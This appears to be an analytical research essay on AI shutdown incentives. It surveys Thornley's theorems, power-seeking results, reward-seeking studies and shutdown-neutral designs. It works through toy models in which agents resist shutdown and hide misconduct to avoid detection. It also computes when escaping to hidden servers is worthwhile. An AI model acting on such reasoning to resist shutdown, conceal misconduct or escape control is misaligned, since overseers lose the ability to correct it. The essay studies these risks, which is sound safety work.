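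The models that identified with their weights approved the plan 74% of the time if the replacement was an identical model running elsewhere, and 18% of the time if it was unrelated. For models that identified with their preferences, the figures were 84% and 13%. Models that identified with the running process usually rejected both plans, approving them 11% and 5% of the time, since the process would end either way. The untrained models approved each plan about half the time and slightly preferred the unrelated replacement.

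Hao and Ho also asked the models to configure a more capable successor. The untrained models chose to have it follow the operator 96% of the time. Models that identified with their family, goal or preferences chose to make it a continuation of themselves 43% to 48% of the time. Models that identified with their weights or the running process, neither of which a new model could share, did so only about 10% of the time. These were multiple-choice answers to hypothetical questions. Still, training on statements about what a model is and when it ends changed which kinds of ending the model would accept, even though none of the statements expressed a wish to survive.

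### Successors that an agent cannot trust

A successor is a good hedge only if it shares the agent's goal. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI able to build a more capable successor would usually have good reason not to, because a successor with a different goal would threaten its maker for the same reasons it would threaten humans. This contradicts the more common view that an AI would improve itself as soon as it could, because greater ability helps with almost any goal.

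His example is an AI trained to make paper clips. If its goal counts only the clips it makes itself, a successor with the same kind of goal, even an exact copy, would count only its own clips and compete with it for metal. This conflict disappears if both goals count every clip in the world, but an AI may not have learned the goal that its designers wrote down. The first AI may have come to value bending metal because bending earned it rewards in training. A more capable successor trained on the same rewards might discover casting and come to value that instead.

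Such mismatches have occurred in real systems. Salib describes an AI that was rewarded for opening chests, each of which needed a key, where keys were scarce. When researchers moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half the keys were useless. An AI that wanted to pass on its learned goals would first have to find them among billions of parameters, which neither people nor AI systems knew how to do when Salib wrote.

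Salib accepts that an AI might willingly give way to a successor perfectly aligned with its highest priorities. But he thinks that recognising the danger of a misaligned successor is easier than improving AI, and that improving AI is easier than aligning it. He therefore predicts that if AI systems have any say, progress will stall at roughly human-level ability until they learn to align their successors. No such pause has appeared. Kinniment and colleagues reported in 2026 that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly, and Hao and Ho note that models increasingly help to build their own successors. This counts against Salib's prediction only if those models have goals they stand to lose and enough influence to protect them.

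His argument is also weaker for an agent in danger. Suppose the forest needs fifty more years of tending, and the agent can hand it over permanently to a successor that is certain to last that long. The forest will survive if the successor shares the agent's goal and die otherwise. An agent with a hazard of 10% a year has a 0.7% chance of finishing the job itself, so it should hand over even if the successor has only a 1% chance of sharing its goal. An agent with a hazard of 1% a year has a 61% chance of finishing, so it should hand over only if it is more than 61% confident that the successor shares its goal. The threat of shutdown can thus push a world-regarding agent into building a successor it barely trusts, and greater safety makes it more cautious about handing over.

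A long line of successors also gives the goal more opportunities to change. If each agent lasts five years on average, and each handover has a 10% chance of corrupting the goal, the goal has a hazard of about 2% a year. Doubling the agents' average lifespan or halving the chance of corruption would halve this figure. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) finds that repeated self-modification can move an agent away from its original goal exponentially fast if the agent sometimes makes poor choices, but not if it merely has inaccurate knowledge.

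### Goals that end with the episode

World-regarding goals may be rare in practice. Salib points out that rewarding an AI whenever anyone made a paper clip would teach it very little, so designers reward it for what it does itself. He thinks the goals it learns are therefore likely to refer to itself. The original feedback argument would apply to such an agent, but the argument's strength would depend on how much future reward the agent cared about.

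*Scheming AIs* (2023) distinguishes between an AI that wants reward on the current training episode and one that wants to maximise its reward over all time. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward with the current action, so it may cover less than one transcript or more than one. If an episode lasts a week, cutting the hazard from 10% a year to 1% raises the agent's chance of finishing it from 99.8% to 99.98%. This gives an agent that cares only about that episode almost no reason to plan differently. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* points out that such an agent also loses nothing if its developers withdraw it from use afterwards. The feedback can occur only if the agent cares about reward beyond the episode or treats its whole deployment as a single long episode, which Redwood Research takes seriously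 as a possibility.

The post about on-episode and beyond-episode reward tentatively gives a 55% chance that near-future reward-seeking AI systems will care only about reward in the current episode, and a 45% chance that they will care about reward beyond it, such as reward received by every model with the same weights. It also suggests that the two motivations are so similar that a change in the AI's idea of itself could turn one into the other. An agent's horizon could then jump from a week to many years even if its hazard stayed the same.

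Redwood Research describes another possible product of training, an AI whose final goal is to keep its influence over how the deployed model behaves, even if it has to give up reward to do so. Unlike the chess robot, which needs to stay switched on to win, this AI values its persistence as an end in itself. Developers who notice reward-seeking and train against it may end up with this kind of AI, because it is harder to detect.

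*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) provides evidence that training produces reward-seeking. The researchers took checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents, so that one copy learned that the grader preferred a certain coding style and the other learned the opposite. Both sets of documents described the user or the developer as having the opposite preference to the grader. The later the checkpoint, the more its code tended to follow the grader's supposed preference. But the paper's definition of reward-seeking covers both models that value the grader's approval for itself and models that use it to protect some other goal, so the result can't show whether the goals behind the behaviour are self-regarding or world-regarding.

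*Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward strengthens certain habits of thought in an agent but doesn't generally become the agent's goal. An AI rewarded for picking up trash might come to seek out trash and put it away, which is closer to a goal about the world itself. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* adds that an AI which always sought reward on the current episode would be less trustworthy than the models people use every day.

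Nobody knows which of these goals training tends to produce, so the effect of making an AI system less likely to be shut down is also uncertain. The table assumes no pure time preference.

| What the agent values | What ends the payoffs | Does a lower hazard make it aim further ahead? | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own reward for as long as it runs | The agent's end | Yes | It will give up more for lasting safety |
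| Reward on the current episode | The end of the episode | Hardly, unless the episode is very long | Almost nothing |
| Reward to every copy with the same weights | The loss of every copy | Only if the hazard shared by all copies falls | It needs fewer spare copies if each copy is safer |
| The consumption of a dynasty of constant size | Extinction | Only if the risk of extinction falls | Slow projects become more attractive if that risk falls |
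| Its own influence over a deployed model | The loss of that influence | Yes | It will give up more reward to keep its influence |
| A forest standing in 200 years | The loss of the forest | No, because it already aims 200 years ahead | It can take longer to act, avoid irreversible steps and be more selective about successors |

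## Why a longer horizon strengthens the motive to avoid shutdown

The feedback argument also needs a link in the other direction, in which planning further ahead makes an agent willing to give up more to stay switched on. This follows from V = u/(ρ + h) if the agent adds up discounted payoffs and gets nothing after shutdown. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from weaker assumptions, which makes it easier to see what the conclusion depends on.

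### Thornley's shutdown problem

Thornley addresses the shutdown-button problem that Soares and colleagues studied, and stresses that the agent must also do its job well while it runs. DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero is easy to shut down because it doesn't know that people can do so and has no way to stop them. The problem arises with agents that know about the button and can interfere with it. Readers can take Thornley's statements about what such an agent prefers to mean only that it acts as if it has those preferences.

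Suppose there is a 10% chance that the owner presses the timber agent's button if the agent leaves it alone, a 1% chance if the agent tries to prevent the press, and a 50% chance if it tries to provoke one. Under Thornley's First Theorem, the agent will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and to provoke the press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button pressed. Either attempt makes the outcome the agent prefers more likely. The theorem assumes that the attempt uses up no resources and that the agent doesn't mind making it.

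The Second Theorem concerns how often an agent will have such a preference. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can find between zero and five of them in either a short run or a long one. If it is competent, it prefers more facts to fewer when the runs are equally long. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can be indifferent in at most six of them. For example, if it is indifferent between a short run and a long run with three facts each, it must prefer a long run with four facts to that short run. It has a preference in the other 30 or more pairs, but the theorem doesn't determine whether it prefers the long run or the short one.

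### The Third Theorem

In practice, interfering with a button takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goal. The Third Theorem concerns whether this is enough to deter it. Thornley writes each possible future as a list of how much the agent achieves at each step, which he calls a vector of utilities. In ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩, the agent achieves 6 at the first step and 2 at the second, then shuts down at the third. He makes four assumptions about the agent's preferences:

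- Completeness: given any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Option Set Independence: its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Pareto Indifference: it is indifferent between two futures if they contain the same achievements at every step and the same time of shutdown.

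He also assumes Minimal Patience, which means that in at least one case the agent accepts less at an earlier step for the sake of more at a later one. If X ≻ Y means that the agent likes X better than Y, the formal condition is that, for some set of values, both of these hold:

⟨a, i − e, b, j + ke, c⟩ ≻ ⟨a, i, b, j, c⟩

⟨a, i, b, j, c⟩ ≻ ⟨a, i + e, b, j − le, c⟩

Here i is what the agent achieves at an earlier step, j is what it achieves at a later step, and e is a positive amount that it gives up or gains at the earlier step. The numbers k and l determine how much j changes in return. The letters a, b and c stand for whatever happens, if anything, before, between and after the two steps.

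For example, suppose i = j = 10, e = 5, k = l = 1.2, and nothing else happens. The agent then prefers ⟨5, 16⟩ to ⟨10, 10⟩, and ⟨10, 10⟩ to ⟨15, 4⟩. By Completeness, it must either prefer one of ⟨10, 10⟩ and ⟨10, shutdown⟩ to the other or be indifferent between them.

Suppose the agent prefers to continue rather than shut down. It prefers ⟨5, 16⟩ to ⟨10, 10⟩ and ⟨10, 10⟩ to ⟨10, shutdown⟩, so by Transitivity it prefers ⟨5, 16⟩ to ⟨10, shutdown⟩. It would therefore accept 5 instead of 10 at the first step to avoid shutdown and get 16 at the second.

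If the agent prefers to stop, the same reasoning leads to the opposite conclusion. It prefers ⟨10, shutdown⟩ to ⟨10, 10⟩ and ⟨10, 10⟩ to ⟨15, 4⟩, so it would give up an extra 5 at the first step in order to shut down at the second. If it is indifferent, both conclusions follow, because Transitivity also implies that a preference still holds when one of the options is replaced by another that the agent likes equally well.

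Putting the letters back gives the theorem. For every set of values that satisfies the two patience conditions, at least one of these statements is true:

- ⟨a, i − e, b, j + ke, c⟩ ≻ ⟨a, i, b, shutdown⟩
- ⟨a, i, b, shutdown⟩ ≻ ⟨a, i + e, b, j − le, c⟩

A more patient agent will make these trades at smaller values of k and l, so e can be larger if the later amounts ke and le stay the same. More patient agents will therefore give up more to prevent or cause shutdown, but their patience does not determine which they want.

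Thornley uses the fact-finding agent to show why an agent might prevent shutdown. To be of much use, he argues, it should prefer finding 101 facts at the second step to finding 50 at the first, so it should prefer ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩. Suppose also that an extra step in which it finds nothing makes no difference to it, so it is indifferent between ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩ and ⟨50, shutdown⟩. By Transitivity, it prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, shutdown⟩. If it can avoid shutdown at the second step only by spending the whole first step on the attempt, it will give up the 50 facts to do so.

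If the agent multiplies the value of facts at the next step by a discount factor γ, the 101 facts are worth 101γ to it now. At a γ of 0.5 they are worth 50.5, so it would give up at most 50 facts to get them. At 0.9 the limit rises to 90, and at 0.99 to 99. As γ approaches 0, the number it would give up falls to zero.

### Patience and danger

Thornley's sense of patience doesn't quite fit the feedback argument. His lists already specify when the agent shuts down, so an agent's preferences between them reflect its pure time preference, ρ, and not its hazard. An agent whose hazard falls therefore doesn't become more patient in his sense.

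An agent will give up more to avoid the shutdown button when other dangers to it shrink, even if its preferences stay the same, because whatever it saves for later is less likely to go to waste. Suppose the fact-finding agent has a γ of 0.9 and a 50% chance of being ended by a hardware failure before the second step, even if nobody presses the button. Avoiding the press is then worth about 45 facts, so the agent won't give up 50 to do it. If the chance of hardware failure falls to 10%, avoiding the press is worth about 82 facts, so the agent will give up 50.

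Designers could respond by training agents to be impatient. Thornley considers this promising, but notes that impatience also makes agents less useful. An agent with no patience would care only about its next action and, as he puts it, would appear to be "flailing wildly". The trade-off is severe for agents that act quickly. If an agent acts once a second, a γ of 0.99 per action gives it an effective horizon of only about 100 seconds, and it needs a γ of about 0.99999 to plan a day ahead. In Thornley's view, whether impatience is a workable safeguard depends on whether people can ensure that interfering with the button actually requires a greater sacrifice than a usefully patient agent would accept.

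### Why most goals might favour survival

The Third Theorem leaves open whether an agent will want to prevent shutdown or cause it. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) argues that most goals favour preventing it. The paper studies agents that move between a finite number of states, collect a reward in each, and always follow the best policy for their rewards and their discount factor γ.

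In the main example, the agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down, and it can't reverse the choice. The right-hand room has two spots beyond its entrance, and the agent can stay at either for as long as it likes. The left-hand room also has two spots, but the agent can stay at only one of them. If it visits the other, it must go back at the next step. If the agent shuts down, it stays in that state forever and keeps collecting whatever reward the state has.

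Suppose every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. As γ approaches 0, only the next state matters. The two entrances and the shutdown state are equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is the best choice a third of the time.

At a γ of 1, the agent maximises its average reward over the long run. The entrances no longer matter, because the agent passes through them only once. Shutdown now has to beat both spots in the right-hand room, the one spot on the left where the agent can stay, and going back and forth between the two spots on the left. Shutdown is best about 24% of the time. If the rooms had 99 spots where the agent could stay, shutdown would be best only about 1% of the time at a γ of 1, but still a third of the time as γ approached 0.

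The general proof doesn't depend on how the rewards are distributed. If any set of rewards makes shutdown the best long-run choice, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state where the agent can stay means shutdown is no longer best. Every set of rewards that favours shutdown therefore has a counterpart that favours survival, or several if there are several such states. Turner and colleagues use "most" to mean most of the possible rearrangements of a set of rewards.

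The power of a state is how well an agent there can expect to do from the next step on, averaged over many possible reward functions and scaled to a single step. With random rewards between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2 at any γ. A spot in the right-hand room has a power of 2/3 at any γ, because the agent can settle at whichever spot is better. For the spot on the left where the agent can stay, power falls from 2/3 to about 0.58 as γ rises from 0 to 1. The agent must leave the other left-hand spot after one step, which is a drawback only if it looks more than one step ahead. Patience can therefore reduce the power of a state that offers short-term choice, though shutdown has the least power throughout. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), suggests more generally that short-sighted agents might tend to accumulate short-term power and far-sighted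 agents long-term power.

In this model, a patient agent avoids shutdown because it has more chances of finding something better elsewhere, whereas in V = u/(ρ + h) it does so because shutdown would end its rewards. Both mechanisms make a patient agent more likely to avoid shutdown.

Turner and colleagues prove their widely applicable result about shutdown only for γ = 1. They conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Their results cover only agents that follow the best possible policy, which real agents rarely do. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extend the results to many imperfect decision procedures. These procedures must be retargetable, meaning that a change in their parameters, such as rewards, can redirect them from one outcome to another.

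### Goals learned in training

Training selects an agent's goals, so they are not random. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) therefore counts only goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training. More than one goal can fit, as happened in the video game CoinRun. Researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end, because running to the end had earned the same rewards in training as reaching the coin.

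Krakovna and Kramar suppose that an agent must choose between shutting down and continuing, and that it encountered none of the possible next states in training. They also assume that no reward is negative and that the agent collects the reward for shutting down only once. It can return to certain other states repeatedly. To compare such a state with shutdown, the proof adds up the agent's visits to it, multiplying each visit by γ for every step of delay after the first step. This total must exceed 1.

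If it does, a goal can favour shutdown only if shutting down has a higher reward than a single visit to the other state. Swapping the two rewards then produces a goal that favours continuing. The new goal fits the training data just as well, because neither state occurred in training. If n states meet the condition, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training data lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

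The discount factor, γ, determines how many states meet the theorem's condition. Suppose the agent can reach one state in two steps, nine in ten steps and ninety in a hundred steps, and can stay in any of them forever. At a γ of 0.6, only the nearest state qualifies, so at least half of the goals favour avoiding shutdown. At 0.9, ten states qualify and the share is at least 91%. At 0.99, all hundred qualify and the share is at least 99%. At 0.4, none qualifies, so the theorem gives no reason to expect such an impatient agent to avoid shutdown, though it still might.

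### What counting goals can show

These shares are probabilities only if all the goals are equally likely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements of a reward function may be more likely in practice than others. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this undermines the inference from most reward functions to any given agent, because an agent acts on its own values and not on rearranged versions of them. He imagines himself valuing helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives the values of a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list produces many more rearrangements that favour crime, but doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime.

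He also proposes replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. By the same counting argument, agents with most goals would prefer to enter Dreamland, which would give engineers an easy way to make them harmless. A sophisticated agent might instead treat all those states as roughly equivalent to shutdown, but then the number of available states was never a good guide to what the agent would do.

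In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects to Krakovna and Kramar on similar grounds. Someone who has never seen an unattended albino snake can still work out that they shouldn't steal it, because they have learned what theft is. Modern AI models also learn general features of situations, so one that has learned to honour shutdown requests may well honour them in unfamiliar settings. Krakovna and Kramar list the random choice of goal as a simplifying assumption that needs further study. CoinRun shows that agents can learn the wrong lesson from training, but Thorstad replies that many such examples involve very simple systems. His objection seems right about the percentages, since a share of 99% does not mean that 99 out of 100 trained agents will resist shutdown.

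Gallow questions the conclusion even for agents whose desires are random. He proves that in a one-off choice between two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either, so it has an even chance of preferring survival to shutdown. When more than two acts are available, the bias towards leaving less to chance could even count against survival, because a novel and disruptive agent may make the future harder to predict by surviving.

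An agent is more likely to prefer survival when surviving would give it further choices. Suppose that by continuing, an agent could choose any of three outcomes and be certain of getting it, that shutdown would lead to a fourth, and that the agent's desires for the four are random and independent. It will prefer to continue 75% of the time, because its favourite is three times as likely to be among the outcomes that require survival. Gallow finds a bias of this kind towards acts that allow more choices later. But such acts also tend to leave more to chance, which creates a bias against them, and in a reply to readers of *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft of his paper, he wrote that he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular decision.

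An agent with a γ of 0 is always in the one-off case, however many choices lie ahead of it, while a patient agent gives weight to those later choices. Patience can therefore create a bias towards survival in agents with random desires, but its strength depends on what the agent will be able to choose and how well it can predict the results.

### Other goals, and requests to stop

Thorstad's other main objection is that survival can help an agent achieve one of its goals without helping it achieve all of them together. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. An AI system might similarly value both finishing its work and respecting people's wishes. To predict that it will resist shutdown, one needs to know all of its goals and how it weighs them. Sharadin's *Promotionalism,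 Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* adds that arguments like Bostrom's also need an account of what it means to promote a goal.

The Third Theorem avoids part of this objection. It concerns the agent's preferences between complete futures, which take into account all of its goals and any drawbacks, so Thornley doesn't infer what the agent will do from the usefulness of survival for a single goal. But Thorstad is right that we still need evidence about whether the agent prefers to continue, all things considered.

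But his standard of proof is higher than the feedback argument requires. He asks whether agents would resist shutdown even if their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe if they kept running, and many goals give an agent strong reason to avoid a catastrophe. The feedback argument needs only an agent that gives up something for its own safety in ordinary circumstances. Another reason to expect this doesn't depend on counting goals. Developers train agents to get things done, and an agent usually gets more done if it is still running. An owner who wants timber will want an agent that values selling it, and that agent will usually have a reason to keep running.

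It is less clear what happens once somebody asks the agent to stop. Thorstad compares the agent to his dog, which prefers to eat the disgusting things it finds on walks but drops them when told to. A request to shut down is also evidence that something is wrong. Suppose the owner's request convinces the timber agent that, by its own standards, each further year of operation would do one unit of net harm. Its u changes from 1 to −1, so the lower its hazard, the more it would give up to be shut down. A longer horizon therefore gives an agent that trusts its owner's judgement a stronger reason to comply.

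Thornley doubts that developers can rely on training an agent to dislike interfering with its shutdown button. An agent penalised for blocking access to the button might learn an aversion only to that method. It could still mislead people about its behaviour, build a decoy button or enlist other agents to help. The aversion might also be too weak to withstand an unusually good opportunity. Patience makes both problems worse, because a patient agent will give up more to find a method that its training didn't cover. Thorstad replies that developers need to instil this specific aversion only if the agent is otherwise inclined to resist shutdown. They disagree, in effect, about how reliably concern for people's wishes carries over from training to new situations. Theorems can't settle that, but experiments in which models can interfere with their own shutdown provide more direct evidence.

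### The preference that patience magnifies

Patience strengthens whatever preference an agent already has between continuing and stopping. Krakovna and Kramar's proof relies on rewards never being negative, and without that condition the preference can change. Suppose shutting down has a reward of −1, collected once, and the only alternative has a reward of −2 at every visit. The agent prefers to shut down. Swapping the rewards makes shutdown worth −2 and each visit −1, but a patient agent expects many visits, so it still prefers to shut down. In this case, raising the discount factor γ strengthens the agent's preference for shutting down.

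An agent can also have a long goal horizon without any motive to survive. Suppose the forest agent has signed its permanent covenant and can do nothing more for the forest. Its goal still extends 200 years ahead, but staying on would not change the forest's chances, so it has no reason to give up anything to avoid shutdown.

Removing the preference for avoiding shutdown is harder in an agent that always has more useful work to do. If the agent is made indifferent between shutdown and one particular future, it will still prefer a better future to shutdown. For example, if it is indifferent between ⟨10, 10⟩ and ⟨10, shutdown⟩, it will prefer ⟨10, 11⟩ to ⟨10, shutdown⟩, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up at the first step to get the 11. The Second Theorem shows that this problem is general for useful agents that satisfy Thornley's assumptions.

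The proof fails if the agent has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which Completeness rules out. An agent with such a gap between two options neither prefers one nor is exactly indifferent, so slightly improving either option need not create a preference. If there is a gap between ⟨10, 10⟩ and ⟨10, shutdown⟩, an agent that prefers ⟨5, 16⟩ to ⟨10, 10⟩ may or may not prefer it to ⟨10, shutdown⟩. Some proposed designs try to create gaps of this kind between all futures of different lengths. The feedback argument therefore gives an agent a motive to survive, however patient it is, only if the agent prefers continuing to stopping.

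## Whether credible shutdown keeps horizons short

A shutdown is credible if the agent expects it to happen whenever its conditions hold. How far ahead the agent plans depends on how often it expects those conditions to hold, and on whether its own conduct affects this. An agent can therefore face credible shutdown and still plan far ahead, so credibility alone doesn't stop the feedback.

Suppose three plantation owners each have an off switch that never fails. The first switches an agent off every night and on again every morning. These nightly shutdowns barely affect the agent's horizon, because it resumes each morning where it left off. The second holds a yearly lottery and permanently retires about one agent in ten, however well they have worked. Each agent has a hazard of about 10% a year that it can't influence, so its effective horizon can't exceed ten years. The third retires an agent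 only for breaking the rules. An agent that keeps the rules can expect to run for decades, so it has reason to plan that far ahead.

### A shutdown beyond the agent's reach

Suppose the timber agent faces a hazard of 0.10 a year from the lottery and another 0.10 from hardware failure, which it can prevent. With u = 1 and ρ = 0.01, the value of continuing is 1/0.21, or about 4.8. Preventing hardware failure raises it to 9.1, a gain of 4.3. Without the lottery, the same protection would raise it from 9.1 to 100, a gain of 91. The lottery therefore makes the agent's motive to protect its hardware about 1/21 as strong.

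An uncontrollable hazard affects the agent's decisions about reducing the other hazard exactly as extra pure time preference would. It lowers the ceiling on the agent's horizon from 100 years to about 9, and the most that any halving of the other hazard could be worth from 17 years' payoff to 1.6. The far-sighted agent that earlier gave up 10 years' payoff for each of six halvings would now make none.

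This restraint lasts only while the agent cannot escape the lottery. Suppose it finds a way to run on hidden servers, where neither hardware failure nor the owner can end it. Removing both hazards raises the value of continuing to run to 100, a gain of 95. The agent would give up ninety years' payoff to remove both hazards, although it wouldn't give up five to remove either one alone. An evaluator who offered it one protection at a time would badly underestimate how much it would do to survive.

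Random retirement is also a wasteful way to shorten horizons. To keep an agent's horizon to a month, the owner would have to retire agents after a month on average, including the good ones. Even then, an agent that valued its replacements' rewards would still plan beyond its own retirement.

### Shutdown as a punishment

The owner who retires agents only for misconduct avoids this waste, but doesn't keep their horizons short. Suppose an agent has a hazard of 0.01 a year if it complies with the rules and 0.50 if it defies them, with ρ still at 0.01. The compliant agent's effective horizon is 1/0.02, or 50 years. If compliance pays u a year and defiance pays d, defiance is worth more only if

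d/u > (ρ + hazard of defiance) / (ρ + hazard of compliance)

The right-hand side is 0.51/0.02. Because the agent would lose a long future if it were shut down, the threat deters it unless defiance yields over 25 times as much per year as compliance.

If ρ is 1 instead, the agent's horizon is about a year, and it hardly matters to the agent whether it lasts two years or a hundred. Defiance then needs to yield only about 1.5 times as much as compliance. Deterrence depends on the agent's patience, so a designer who makes an agent short-sighted also makes the threat of shutdown less effective.

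Random shutdowns also weaken the deterrent, because an agent that will probably be gone in ten years anyway has less reason to comply. If the owner keeps the punishment and adds random shutdowns, the hazards become 0.11 for compliance and 0.60 for defiance, and defiance needs to yield only about five times as much as compliance to be worthwhile.

An agent might also try to escape the threat altogether. Suppose that success would free it from every hazard within its reach and that failure would end it at once. The attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is higher than

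(ρ + hazard after escaping) / (ρ + hazard of compliance)

| Agent | Horizon if it complies | How many times as much defiance must pay | Chance of success needed to attempt escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient (ρ = 0.01) | 50 years | 25.5 | 50% |
| Patient, with a lottery it can't escape | 8.3 years | 5.1 | 92% |
| Patient, with a lottery it can escape | 8.3 years | 5.1 | 8% |
| Impatient (ρ = 1) | 1 year | 1.5 | 99% |

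The impatient agent has almost no interest in escape because the benefits lie mostly in the future, but modest gains from misconduct tempt it. The patient agent is hard to tempt with quick gains but will attempt escape if it has an even chance of success. The worst combination is a patient agent that faces frequent shutdown and can find a way around it, since it has little to lose if the attempt fails and a lot to gain if it succeeds.

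All of this assumes that the owner notices misconduct. If the agent can hide its misconduct well enough that defiance carries a hazard of only 0.02, even the patient agent will defy the rules for 1.5 times the payoff. An agent threatened with shutdown can therefore lower its hazard by behaving well or by avoiding detection, and patience makes both more attractive.

### Building in impatience

A designer who doesn't want to rely on threats can raise ρ directly. Thornley suggests using a time-discounted reward, though this would make the agent somewhat less useful.

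On the timber task, a designer can remove most of the agent's motive for self-protection without spoiling the work by giving it a higher ρ. The agent will wait fifteen years for the larger sale only if ρ and its hazard add up to less than about 7.8% a year. With a ρ of 7% and a hazard of 0.5%, it still waits, and it would give up about one year's payoff to remove the hazard completely. With a ρ of 1%, it would give up 33 years' payoff. But if defiance carries a hazard of 0.50, raising ρ from 1% to 7% also lowers the payoff needed to tempt the agent from 34 times its normal payoff to 7.6 times.

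The compromise depends on knowing which tasks the agent will face. An agent that plants oaks would need a lower ρ than one that grows pines, and an agent patient enough for oaks would give up more for its own safety. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) mentions a related 2022 proposal by Dalrymple to give the agent a goal under which results after a set time don't count, so that it prefers to shut down then. This firmly limits the goal horizon and rules out any task that takes longer.

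### Agents that are neutral about when they stop

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes a design that lets the agent plan ahead but removes its reason to give up anything to survive. POST stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories. A trajectory is one complete run of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. An agent that satisfies POST has preferences between many pairs of runs of the same length, but none between runs of different lengths.

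He defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers an option if it always chooses that option, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. So a timber agent that satisfies POST always takes a one-year run with 20 sales over a one-year run with 10, but chooses randomly between a one-year run and a two-year run, even if one of them has far more sales.

Thornley argues that this does not imply the agent would resist shutdown half the time, because a competent agent in the real world never chooses between certain outcomes. Whatever it does, it might shut down early or late, and resistance only changes the odds, for example from a 99% chance of early shutdown to a 1% chance.

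He then argues that a competent agent won't give up resources to change the odds between outcomes if it has no preference between them. He imagines a shop that gives away ice cream and picks the flavour by spinning a wheel. A customer with no preference between the flavours wouldn't bribe the server to make pistachio more likely. Training should encourage the same habit, since an agent that spends a user's money to influence something the user doesn't care about is doing its job badly. Together with POST, this leads to a condition he calls Neutrality, under which the agent never gives up resources to shift probability between runs of different lengths.

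Suppose an agent cares only about making paper clips, and people want to shut it down. If it allows this, it makes one clip now and has a 90% chance of being off at the next step. If it resists, it makes no clips now, but that chance falls to 10%. In either case, if it is still on at the next step, it makes two clips before it stops. Resisting yields 1.8 clips on average and allowing shutdown yields 1.2, so an agent that maximised the expected number of clips would resist.

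A neutral agent compares the options separately for each length of run. If shutdown comes early, allowing it yields one clip and resisting yields none. If shutdown comes late, allowing it yields three clips and resisting yields two. Allowing shutdown is better in both cases, so the agent allows it. Thornley expects the same result in almost every case, because resistance nearly always uses time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goal.

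This design blocks the feedback argument at the step where a longer horizon gives the agent a reason to give something up in order to survive. The agent can still make long-term investments. In one of Thornley's examples, it can earn a user $1 now, or $3 at the next step if it is still running. Neutrality alone doesn't decide between these options, because each is better for one of the two possible run lengths. A stronger condition, Neutrality+, adds up the utilities for the different lengths without weighting them by their real probabilities. The quick option scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the investment scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

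Designers can adjust how much each length counts, which makes the agent behave as if it had whatever hazard they choose. Its planning then depends on the hazard assumed in training rather than the real one, so becoming safer doesn't lengthen its horizon. The drawback is that greater danger doesn't shorten it either. A timber agent trained to act as if its hazard were 1% a year would start growing trees for a sale in fifteen years even if it knew its owner would almost certainly retire it next month.

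### What neutrality gives up

The threat of shutdown also doesn't deter a neutral agent. Thornley gives the example of an agent that can earn a user $1 by working or $2 by stealing. The agent has a 99% chance of being shut down at the next step if it steals and a 1% chance if it works. If it survives, it will earn another $100. Working is worth $100 to the user on average, and stealing $3. But stealing earns a dollar more than working when runs of the same length are compared, so the neutral agent steals.

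Thornley accepts that this is a drawback. He replies that the agent will at least let people shut it down, after which they can retrain it to care about not stealing. They can correct its other faults in the same way, so they need to get only POST right at the first attempt. This works for thefts that people notice and can undo. It is less reassuring if a single reckless act could do enormous damage, because shutting the agent down afterwards would be too late.

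Penalties other than shutdown still affect a neutral agent. Thornley suggests that people could pledge to stop supporting or trading with agents that resist shutdown. The agent takes such a penalty into account because it leaves the agent worse off for resisting even if the length of the run stays the same. An owner of neutral agents would therefore need fines or similar penalties to do what the threat of retirement does with patient agents.

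Neutral agents can still protect themselves from accidents. Thornley defines shutdown as the arrival of a particular signal, so a robot hit by a car hasn't shut down in this sense. Suppose a rubbish-collecting robot will receive the signal at the fifth step whatever it does. If it crosses a busy road immediately, it has an even chance of gaining 4 units of utility or none, for an average of 2. It waits for the road to clear because it is then certain to gain 3.

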